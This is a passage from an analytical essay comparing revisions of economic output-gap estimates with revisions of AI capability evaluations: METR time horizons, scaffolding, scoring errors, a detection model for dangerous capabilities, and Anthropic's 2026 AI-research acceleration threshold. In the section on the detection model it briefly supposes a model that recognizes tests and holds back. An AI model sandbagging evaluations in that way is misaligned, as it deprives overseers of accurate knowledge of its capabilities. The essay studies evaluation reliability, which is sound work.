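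More elaborate models have the same difficulty in another form. Watson's model assumes a constant average growth rate. As US growth slowed, each re-estimate lowered that rate and, with it, the estimates of potential output in earlier years. Re-estimating the parameters typically moved this model's estimate of the gap by 1.68 points, compared with 1.19 for correcting the data and 1.03 for adding later quarters. The typical revision was 2.78 points in Watson's model and 3.97 in Kuttner's, which adds an equation for inflation. Including inflation should help, since it is the reason for estimating the gap, but the extra equation has parameters of its own that also have to be estimated.

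Potential output is a kind of trend, and the same problem arises when an AI developer has to judge a trend, such as whether a jump in test scores is a fluke or the start of faster progress. The problem does not apply directly to a test of a finished model, because the model's ability on the day of the test does not depend on how good later models turn out to be.

### What a wrong gap does to policy

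Suppose inflation is 5 percent and the real-time estimate of the output gap is −6 percent. The Taylor rule gives an interest rate of 1 + 7.5 − 3 = 5.5 percent. If economists later revise the gap to −2 percent, the rule gives 1 + 7.5 − 1 = 7.5 percent. After subtracting inflation, the rate was 0.5 percent when it should have been 2.5 percent, so the central bank was stimulating the economy when, by the rule, it should have been slightly restraining it.

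If the error persists, inflation settles at the wrong level. It stops changing when the true gap is zero and the real interest rate equals the natural rate, which means that the rule's two correction terms have to cancel out. For a central bank that sees a gap of −6 percent when the true gap is zero,

0.5(π − 2) + 0.5(−6) = 0

so π = 8. A bank that aims for 2 percent inflation and follows its rule faithfully ends up with 8 percent. Orphanides (2000), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, uses this calculation to argue that something similar happened to the United States in the 1970s.

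### The dispute over the 1970s

US inflation rose in the late 1960s and stayed high through the 1970s, a period known as the Great Inflation. Taylor applied his rule for setting interest rates to the period using revised data, and found that the Federal Reserve had kept rates well below those the rule prescribed. He concluded that following the rule would have prevented the inflation. Orphanides applied the rule to late 1968 through 1979 using the figures the government had published at the time, and found that the prescribed rates were close to those the Federal Reserve actually set.

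The official estimate of the output gap was too low by about 2 points in 1969 and by more than 10 in 1975. Part of the error came from bad data. In 1975, statisticians had measured output itself as much as 5 points too low. Data revisions are normally much smaller, so better statistics would have helped a good deal that year.

The rest of the error was in potential output. Official estimates put its growth at 4 percent a year in the late 1960s and 4.3 percent from 1970. This was reasonable after two decades of 4.2 percent annual economic growth, but growth averaged only 2.8 percent from 1970 to 1998. The government lowered its estimate to 4 percent in 1974, 3.75 in 1976, 3.5 in 1977 and 3 in 1979, but each figure was still too high. It also began the 1970s assuming a natural rate of unemployment of 4 percent, while later estimates put it at 6. By the rule of thumb of the time, each point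 of unemployment corresponded to 3 points of output, so this assumption alone could account for an error of 6 points.

If potential output corresponds to the threshold T in an AI framework, the longest-lasting mistake of the 1970s was an error in T. This analogy is not evidence about AI.

The records of the Federal Reserve's policy committee show that the estimated output gap influenced at least one decision. In August 1970 the members split six to six on whether to ease policy further. Those against pointed to inflation, which was still above 4 percent. A governor on the other side argued that output would be 5.5 to 6 percent below potential by the following spring, which was "not satisfactory as a goal of policy", and the committee eased. The output forecast was quite accurate, but the estimate of potential was far off. Half the committee had seen the same estimate and opposed easing, so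 the decision also depended on how much weight members gave it.

A rival explanation is that the Federal Reserve responded too weakly to inflation. In the best-known version, the economists Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler estimated that before 1979 it raised interest rates by less than one percentage point for each percentage-point rise in expected inflation, which let real interest rates fall as inflation rose. On this account, the response became strong enough only after Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979.

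Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation*, re-estimated the response using the information the committee had at the time and found a strong reaction to inflation forecasts both before and after Volcker's appointment. Orphanides (2002), in *Monetary-Policy Rules and the Great Inflation*, estimated the response for 1969 to 1979 at 1.52 points per point of forecast inflation, almost exactly Taylor's 1.5.

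That is good evidence, but it is weaker than it looks because the standard error of 0.24 gives a 95 percent range of about 1.05 to 2, whose lower end is barely above the one-for-one response that stability requires. Such estimates also depend heavily on the data used. For 1987 to 1992, a period of successful policy, Orphanides estimated a response of 1.57 with revised data, 0.79 with real-time data for the current quarter, and 1.83 with real-time forecasts for a year ahead.

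The two sides may also be partly describing the same mistake. The staff's inflation forecasts in the 1970s were on average about 1 percentage point too low. If a central bank responds firmly to forecasts that are repeatedly too low, its response will look weak to anyone using the revised figures.

Political pressure does not seem to explain policy over the whole decade. President Nixon wanted easy money before the 1972 election, and White House tapes record him pressing Arthur Burns, the Federal Reserve's chairman. But if such pressure had driven policy through the decade, interest rates should have been below even those given by the real-time rule, and on the whole they were not. In 1976, also an election year, the rate was about 2 points above the rule's. The rule would have given that higher rate if the output gap had been 4 points higher, and in January 1977 the government revised its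 estimate of potential output for 1976 down by 4 percent. The Federal Reserve had apparently stopped believing the official estimate before the government revised it.

Politics could still have influenced the estimate, because the Council of Economic Advisers, which works for the president, produced the official series. But Orphanides quotes a 1979 review by Peter Clark, the economist behind the 1977 revision, which found that other researchers' estimates of potential output between 1964 and 1974 were similar or even higher. So the Council's optimism was common among economists. Burns and Herbert Stein, who chaired the Council under Nixon, both later blamed a misjudged natural rate of unemployment, and Stein called it his Council's most serious error. Their accounts are some evidence that the mistake was honest, although both men had reason to prefer that explanation.

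On balance, mistaken estimates of the output gap explain the level of interest rates in the 1970s better than politics does, and at least as well as a weak response to inflation. Orphanides argues that policymakers' deeper error was to base policy on a number that nobody could estimate, and that they would probably have done better on employment too if they had concentrated on inflation. This argument led to a search for policy rules that don't use the gap.

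### Whether the errors have a direction

In the 1970s the errors all overstated the slack in the economy. *Output Gap Uncertainty and Real-Time Monetary Policy* (Grigoli, Herman and colleagues, 2015), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study, found the same tendency in most of the world. It compared first estimates of the gap with estimates made seven years later, for an average of 176 countries a year between 1990 and 2007. It calculated most of the gaps from the IMF's growth figures and checked the results against estimates by the IMF's country desks, the teams that follow each economy. The median gap was −0.97 percent in the first estimates and −0.22 percent in the later ones. About a third of the gaps changed sign, ranging from 23 percent in advanced economies to 39 percent in low-income ones. Revisions were 30 to 50 percent larger in downturns.

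In *How Informative Are Real Time Output Gap Estimates in Europe?*, Kangur, Kirabaeva and colleagues (2019) found the same for IMF estimates of the euro area from 1994 to 2017. They traced most of the error to recessions that nobody predicted and to overestimates of what the economies could produce.

A central bank could remove the typical bias that Grigoli and colleagues found by adding 0.75 points to each new estimate of the output gap. Nearly all of the uncertainty would remain, however, because the revisions had a standard deviation of 3.9 points, or 1.7 in advanced economies. The researchers tried to predict the revisions from growth, the quality of a country's data and its policy framework, but could explain only a small share. In five Latin American countries with inflation targets, revisions to the gap accounted for a sizable part of the amount by which inflation missed the target.

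Estimates of the output gap do not always err in the same direction. Quast and Wolters (2023), in *The Federal Reserve's Output Gap*, found that the Federal Reserve staff's estimates for 1980 to 1992 were too low by more than 2 points on average, but that this bias had practically disappeared in the estimates for 1994 to 2006.

### Whether the estimates have become reliable

An earlier paper by the economists Rochelle Edge and Jeremy Rudd had gone further and argued that the staff's estimates had become much more reliable in general. The ratio of revision to gap had fallen from 1.13 in the earlier period to 0.53 in the later one. Edge and Rudd treated the October 2008 estimates as final for the later period. When Quast and Wolters used the December 2016 estimates instead, the ratio for 1994 to 2006 rose to 0.92. After the financial crisis, the staff had reconsidered how much the economy could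 produce, and in March 2012 they revised their estimates as far back as the mid-1990s. The largest revisions generally came after recessions and could reach back two decades, so assessments of the estimates' reliability may also need to be revised.

The strongest evidence that estimates can be stable comes from models that use unemployment. In *Which Output Gap Estimates Are Stable in Real Time and Why?*, Barbarino, Berge and colleagues (2020) compared eleven models on US data from 1965 to 2018. One that combined output, unemployment and inflation had a ratio of 0.50 and got the sign of the gap right 83 percent of the time, compared with 1.05 and 59 percent for the Hodrick-Prescott method. The unemployment rate helps because it is a direct measure of idle workers, so the model relies less on estimating where the trend in output is going. Most of the improvement came from a smaller end-of-sample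 problem, though this was still the largest source of revisions in nearly every model that Barbarino and colleagues decomposed. A second indicator can therefore reduce revisions that better output data cannot, provided that it is closely tied to the hidden quantity. Adding inflation alone gave a smaller and less consistent improvement.

Stable estimates can still be wrong. Barbarino and colleagues point out that a model that always puts the gap at the same number never needs revising and is useless. The natural test is whether the estimates predict inflation, and their record is poor. Orphanides and van Norden, in *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, found that many gaps that seem to predict inflation well in hindsight do much worse in real time. Kangur and colleagues found real-time gaps of no use for predicting inflation in the euro area. In the American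 comparison, no model's inflation forecasts were clearly better than the others'.

Barbarino and colleagues also reported a ratio of 0.49 for the Federal Reserve staff from 1998 to 2013, compared with the 0.92 that Quast and Wolters found for 1994 to 2006. The ratio was lower because the output gap varied far more in the period that included the 2008 recession. The typical revision was nearly the same in both studies, at about 1.2 and 1.3 points. The staff could tell that the economy was below its potential in a very deep slump, but when it was close to its potential, an error of more than a point was still enough to put their estimate on the wrong side.

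## How estimates of AI capability are revised

Estimates of what a finished AI model can do change even though the model stays the same and anyone with access can repeat the tests. Testers find better ways of using the model, replace the tests, discover scoring mistakes, or get results from a slow study of human users. By then the developer has usually released the model.

Economists can measure revisions to output gap estimates because they kept the old data. The closest equivalent in AI is METR's series of time horizons, which covers only a few years but already exists in several versions.

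### What a time horizon measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent horizon as the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. The length is how long a human expert needs, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, times people on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of human time. The curve can be written as

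P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls off. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, listed METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. Those two points put k at about 0.8, and the curve then gives GPT-5 roughly a one-in-four chance on an eight-hour task.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the length of tasks the best models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, put the more recent doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year, and reported that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

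### Better tools for the same model

A language model only produces text. To do a job, it needs software, called a scaffold or harness, that runs its commands, shows it the results and lets it try again. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7 percent of a set of real programming problems with an early scaffold and 28.3 percent with a later one. A tester who had only the early scaffold would have greatly underestimated the model's ability to fix bugs.

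Testers often know that they are underestimating a model's capability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, report that METR expected its results for OpenAI's o1 to be too low because it had limited computing time and little time to improve the scaffold. After release, users can keep improving scaffolds without such a deadline.

It is less clear how much elicitation adds when the tester's setup is already decent. A forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that much of the practical progress in 2025 came from two harnesses, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and criticizes METR for not testing with them. METR tested them in February 2026 and found no clear gain over its own scaffolds, according to a note linked from its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). This is only one comparison on software tasks,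 but it suggests that the very large revisions come from poor starting points. More computing can still help. In the simulated network attack described earlier, performance kept rising with the token budget.

### Replaced and exhausted tests

In January, METR (2026) adopted a new set of tasks and new testing software under the name Time Horizon 1.1. It re-estimated time horizons for 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. This is mildly reassuring, although the intervals were wide enough that even large revisions could fall within them.

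The other 19 models still have only their old estimates. Some were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend, some needed major changes to the software, and some were no longer publicly available. Economists can go back to the 1974 figures at any time, but outside testers can no longer correct their estimate of a model once a company withdraws it.

METR's own published estimates also change between versions. In 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at 92 minutes. A later version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives about 110 minutes, 20 percent higher. At the older pace of doubling every seven months, the difference equals a little under two months of progress.

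That is small compared with the uncertainty when a model nears the top of a suite. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She explained that the suite was nearly saturated, with few very long tasks, and that the human times for those were often guesses. The interval covers 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress even at the faster recent pace. It is also lopsided, as one would expect from a test that has become too easy. The upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is only 2.3 times the lower end.

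In January, Cotra forecast that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. By early March, Cotra considered this much too conservative. The whole forecast range lay within the margin of error of the horizon estimate for a model that customers could already use.

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's ability. It still judged that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the general trend and a small amount of information from Anthropic. As its own tests became less informative, METR came to depend more on the company it was assessing. In September, its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's information, including scores on 212 benchmarks,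 a questionnaire and an interview, and added only a few of METR's own tests.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments, and did worse than people.

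Both changes make testing more expensive. A person has to judge whether a research idea is good, whereas a computer can check whether a program runs. Timing a week-long task properly requires paying several experts for a week each. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year, a suite whose hardest tasks now take one week will need ten-week tasks a year from now to keep up. METR's new suite uses estimated human times for the added tasks, which avoids the expense of timing experts but brings back the guesswork Cotra complained about.

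### Mistakes in the scoring

In the same 2024 OpenAI report, software developers checked 1,699 problems from SWE-bench, the benchmark behind the GPT-4 scores above. They rejected 68 percent, mostly because the description was too vague or because the automatic tests could fail a correct solution. GPT-4o scored 33 percent on 500 problems that passed the check, compared with 16 percent on the original benchmark, which suggests that flawed problems had caused some of its apparent failures.

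Errors can also come from the human completion times. METR normally sets the length of a task at the average time of the people who completed it, leaving out those who failed. If four people try a task and only one succeeds, in two hours, it counts as a two-hour task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the estimates to account for failed attempts, and the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

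The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the ratio between any two models is still right. This helps forecasters but not anyone with a threshold, because a threshold depends on the horizon itself. With an error of a factor of 2.3, a model with an estimated horizon of 40 hours could be at 17 hours or at 92. At the recent pace, horizons grow by that factor in about four months.

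The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans can mean a small or large increase in its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* re-estimated the relation between human time and difficulty from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending AI time horizons from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending them from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

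### Trials that report too late

In biology, quick tests became inconclusive early. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. Passing is not good evidence that the risk is high either, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without resolving this uncertainty, and supported a long laboratory trial to find out more.

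*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of this kind, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together modeled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core steps, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

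The trial had so few successes that a rough 95 percent range for the difference in completion runs from 9 percentage points worse with the models to 6 points better. It therefore could not rule out that the models raised completion by 5 points, which might matter a great deal if many people were trying. It does show that models with strong scores on biology tests had not turned novices into competent laboratory workers.

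The results appeared in February 2026, about eight months after the trial began. If the software horizon of the best models doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow more than fourfold in that time. Nobody knows whether help with laboratory work, which such a trial is supposed to measure, grows at anything like that rate. According to Anthropic, the studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Economists also wait years for good estimates of the output gap, but they can use the corrected figure for last year as a starting point for this year. A trial of last year's model can serve as a similar starting point only if somebody knows how much better the new model is.

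### A model of what the tests miss

Bova and colleagues offer a simple theory of how far testing falls behind. They give each AI system a danger level on a single scale and imagine tests spread along it. The estimate is the highest level that any test detects. They assume that no test detects a level above the system's true one, so the estimate is a lower bound on the true level.

Let Y be the true level and r the sensitivity of the tests, meaning the rate of detection per unit of the scale. Take a short stretch of the scale below Y, of width d. The tests in it detect the ability with a probability of about rd, so they miss it with probability 1 − rd. The estimate can be at or below some level x only if the tests miss in every stretch between x and Y. There are (Y − x)/d of these stretches, which gives

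P(estimate ≤ x) = (1 − rd)^((Y − x)/d)

As the stretches become shorter, this approaches

P(estimate ≤ x) = e^(−r(Y − x))

Bova and colleagues derive the result with a differential equation, which also lets the sensitivity r vary along the scale. When it varies, the area under r between x and Y replaces r(Y − x).

With constant sensitivity, the average shortfall is (1 − e^(−rY))/r. It starts at zero, because an estimate cannot fall below the bottom of the scale, and approaches 1/r as systems become more dangerous. If r = 0.5, the estimate ends up about 2 units too low on average. The chance of noticing that a system has passed a threshold T is

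P(noticed) = 1 − e^(−r(Y − T))

For a system 2 units past the threshold, the probability that the developer would correctly judge it to be past the threshold is 1 − e^(−1), or 63 percent. More than a third of the time, the developer would believe the system was still below the threshold.

| Distance past the threshold | Chance of noticing, r = 0.5 | Chance of noticing, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 39% | 86% |
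| 2 units | 63% | 98% |
| 5 units | 92% | over 99.9% |

Sensitivity is unlikely to stay constant as capability rises, because developers lack hard tests. Bova and colleagues consider a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5. In the case that corresponds to r = 0.5, the chance that the crossing is still undetected at level 10 is just under 10 percent. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, that chance rises to 40 percent. It exceeds 80 percent if the threshold itself lies well inside the poorly tested part of the scale. METR's trouble with Mythos 5 is a practical example of having too few tests at high capability levels.

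They also find it risky to spend the whole testing budget at one level of capability. Systems soon outgrow tests set near the current estimate, while tests set only at the threshold give no warning that systems are approaching it. They recommend splitting the budget between the two, which seems sensible even if the model is only roughly right.

The numbers are illustrative, and no one can say what one unit of danger is. Bova and colleagues looked at real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research and concluded that working out r from them was too difficult for now.

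The assumption that capability lies on a single scale is hard to defend. A system that writes excellent malicious code but gives poor laboratory advice has no obvious place on such a scale. Bova and colleagues point out that the greatest risks may come from combinations of abilities, which testing each ability separately would not reveal.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, so that failing one does not change the chance of failing the next. In practice, a poor scaffold, or a model that recognizes tests and holds back, can spoil all of them at once. If there is a one-in-four chance of such a shared fault, and the fault makes every test miss the dangerous capability, the chance of noticing a system 2 units past the threshold falls from 63 to 47 percent. That chance can never rise above 75 percent, however dangerous the system becomes and however many tests of the same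 kind are added.

Bova and colleagues acknowledge that false positives are plausible in real testing but leave them out to keep the model simple. With false positives, the estimate is no longer a lower bound. These errors matter more here than in most statistics because the estimate depends on the single highest detection, so one false positive can push it above the system's true level. Suppose a suite has 20 tests above that level, and the system has a 2 percent chance of wrongly passing each one, perhaps because the answer was in its training data. The chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33 percent.

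### Which way the errors run

Estimates of the output gap have been wrong in both directions, and there is no general reason why an economist should overestimate potential output rather than underestimate it.

There is reason to expect estimates of AI capability to be too low, because a model can fail a task it is capable of if the prompt is bad, a tool is missing or the test is broken, but it can rarely complete a long task that is beyond it. Most of the revisions above were upward, although they are not a random sample, since a tenfold improvement is more likely to be published than a failed attempt at one. If underestimation were the only problem, a developer could raise every estimate to compensate, much as a central bank could correct for the typical bias in the IMF's output gap estimates.

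But benchmarks have also made models look more useful than they are. METR reported in March 2026 that many AI-written code changes that pass SWE-bench would not be accepted into the software project. A change can pass every automatic test and still be badly written or break something the tests do not cover. As Newsroom America explains, reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks. Scores can therefore rise faster than ability at work that a computer cannot check.

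*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style time horizons at 80 percent success and compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the conversion gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google.

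These ratios probably exaggerate the problem. The long horizons are extrapolations from an index rather than measurements by METR. Employees also hand over vague or impossible tasks, and an 80 percent standard is very sensitive to those. If 15 percent of the tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Even so, these effects would have to be large to explain a factor of 33, and the SWE-bench finding is further evidence of the problem.

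The two kinds of evidence are compatible because they are about different things. Weak elicitation leads testers to underestimate what a model can do on the test's tasks, while the choice of tasks leads them to overestimate how well that ability carries over to messier work. Companies define their thresholds by how much a model would help a real attacker, so both errors affect the estimate, and no constant correction will remove them.

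Whether a test score understates or overstates the danger probably depends on the kind of attack. An employee wants a model that works nearly every time, but a criminal trying to break into a computer may need it to work only once. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance and the attempts are independent, ten of them give an 89 percent chance of at least one success, and the attacker can see at once which one worked. A mediocre score may therefore understate the danger in cybersecurity. In a laboratory, each attempt can take weeks, and a novice may not be able to tell what went wrong, so an excellent score on a biology test may overstate the danger of a biological attack.

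## Acting on forecasts when the data lag: Anthropic's AI research threshold in 2026

Good evidence about an AI model often arrives after its developer has moved on to the next one. One way around the delay is to act on a forecast, as central banks have done for decades. Anthropic did something similar in November 2026, when it declared a capability threshold met because of what it expected from future models.

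### Rules that look ahead

Taylor's original rule responds to inflation over the past year. If a central bank puts in a forecast of inflation over the coming year instead, it has a forecast-based rule:

i = 1 + 1.5πᶠ + 0.5y

Here πᶠ is the forecast. Suppose inflation is 2 percent, the output gap is zero, and the bank's economists expect inflation of 3 percent a year from now. Taylor's version gives an interest rate of 4 percent and the forecast version gives 5.5. Because rates act slowly, a bank that waits until the data show 3 percent inflation will have to tolerate it for at least another year. But if the forecast is wrong and inflation would have stayed at 2 percent, the bank that acted on it has raised rates by 1.5 points unnecessarily.

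Levin, Wieland and Williams (2003), in *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, found that responding to forecasts three years ahead does not work better than responding to forecasts one year ahead. They tested forecast-based rules in five models of the economy that differ in how output and inflation behave. The rules that did well in all five responded to a forecast of inflation one year ahead and to the current output gap, and they moved the interest rate gradually. Rules with longer horizons were less reliable and tended to produce indeterminacy, in which a rule is compatible with many different paths of inflation, and inflation can rise or fall simply because people expect it to.

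For example, suppose people come to expect a burst of inflation, and inflation rises from 2 to 4 percent. Everybody thinks the burst will be over in three years, so a central bank that looks only at the three-year forecast sees 2 percent and leaves its interest rate at 4. Its rate after inflation drops from 2 percent to zero, which stimulates the economy and helps produce the inflation that people expected. If the one-year forecast is 3.5 percent, a bank that uses it sets a rate of 6.25 percent, or 2.25 after inflation, and mildly restrains the economy.

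Expectations do not raise AI test scores, so this mechanism does not apply to AI. The narrower lesson is that a rule based on forecasts should specify how far ahead to look. This lesson rests on the comparison with central banking, not on evidence about AI.

### What counts as double speed

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI systems that automate research in fields where fast progress could upset international security, such as weapons, energy and AI itself. For now the company assesses only AI research. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automation. The second condition was the one that mattered in 2026.

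To take that route, Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the normal rate of progress in overall AI capability. It compares the current pace with two others: the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. Finally, the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

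Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since it rewrote the whole policy in February. On April 2 it changed how it would recognize a crossing, and described the changes as mostly clarification, with some substance. The July 8 revision addressed whether AI could cross the threshold without visibly accelerating progress. If easy discoveries were running out, progress might fall to half its old pace without AI but stay at the old pace with it. AI would then have doubled the speed of research relative to what it would otherwise have been, but nobody would see any acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the slowdown from other causes might continue to cancel out the help from AI. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and it concedes that this has been hard to define in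 a usable way.

The policy includes a worked example of double speed. In an ordinary year, a developer might use 3 times as much computing power and make its algorithms 3 times as efficient, which together is worth 9 times as much computing. Double speed means fitting two ordinary years into one, so the scale-up is 9 × 9 = 81 and not 18. For any acceleration factor a,

scale-up in one year = 9^a

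A factor of 1.97 gives about 76. The difference between 76 and 81 is only eleven days of progress, or 0.03 of an ordinary year, though it looks larger.

Anthropic warns that doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how much the two can differ. In the policy's example, computing power triples every year regardless of researchers' productivity. To double the rate of progress, which means an 81-fold gain in one year, researchers have to make their algorithms 27 times as efficient. That is three ordinary years of work on algorithms in one. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, and that computing power stays fixed, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes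 nine times the labor.

Cotra allows for uncertainty and puts the required increase at 4 to 9 times, then raises it to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. Both numbers are very rough, so their agreement means little. The calculation is more useful as a warning that large productivity gains reported by staff can produce a much smaller acceleration in AI progress. If AI quadrupled the effective labor of every researcher, algorithmic progress would double, the year's scale-up would be 3 × 9 = 27, and the acceleration factor would be only 1.5.

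### From February to August

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it, a possibility the argument had left out. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests. It asked Anthropic for more leading indicators, meaning signs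 that change before the final results do.

By mid-August, when it published its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had some indicators. Zinner recounts that the company publicly said they pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic considered the threshold not yet met but was less confident of this than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

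METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This is a fair complaint because, although both descriptions are accurate, a reader could easily take "less than two" to mean 1.3.

The August report covered Anthropic's models as of July 15. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which METR calls an early warning threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. So almost four months later, the best-informed people still could not settle whether the July models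 had crossed the threshold. At the policy's double speed, a developer's effective computing would have grown nearly fourfold over those months.

### METR's estimate for October

On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of access to the company's staff and data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative. The remaining evidence was mainly an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

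Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main figures. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Taking all its evidence together, METR thought the pace had roughly doubled, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. In the policy's example, these factors give the following scale-ups:

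| Estimate | Factor | Scale-up in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pace | 1 | 9 |
| Low figure that would not surprise METR | 1.3 | 17 |
| Index, models from all developers | 1.4 | 22 |
| Index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 65 |
| Private August figures | 1.97 | 76 |
| Threshold | 2 | 81 |
| High figure that would not surprise METR | 3 | 729 |

Reading the 95 percent interval loosely as a probability distribution gives about a 40 percent chance that the true factor is 2 or more. The choice of data matters even more. The estimated factor falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

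Estimates of the factor also depended on which models they included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces the published figure from at least 1.5 in the late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document on testing and safety that accompanies a release) to about 1.7 in a later card. It reached 1.9 when METR included unreleased models. People outside the company were therefore working with an earlier version of the data.

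METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. That easily satisfies the policy's requirement that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling, but it makes the comparison with a world without AI harder to pass. If AI contributed 80 percent of the extra 0.9, the pace without it would have been about 1.18 times the old one, and 1.9 is only 1.6 times that. On this reading, Anthropic would have needed a factor of almost 2.4 to meet the threshold. A developer could therefore meet one of the two comparisons and miss the other. This does not show that Anthropic was below the threshold, because the wording can be read in other ways and the 80 percent is a guess.

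There is also some doubt about what the index measures. METR's conclusion was about "well-specified tasks", where progress may be faster than in messier work, while the policy refers to overall capability. A doubling on the index could therefore correspond to less than a doubling of overall capability.

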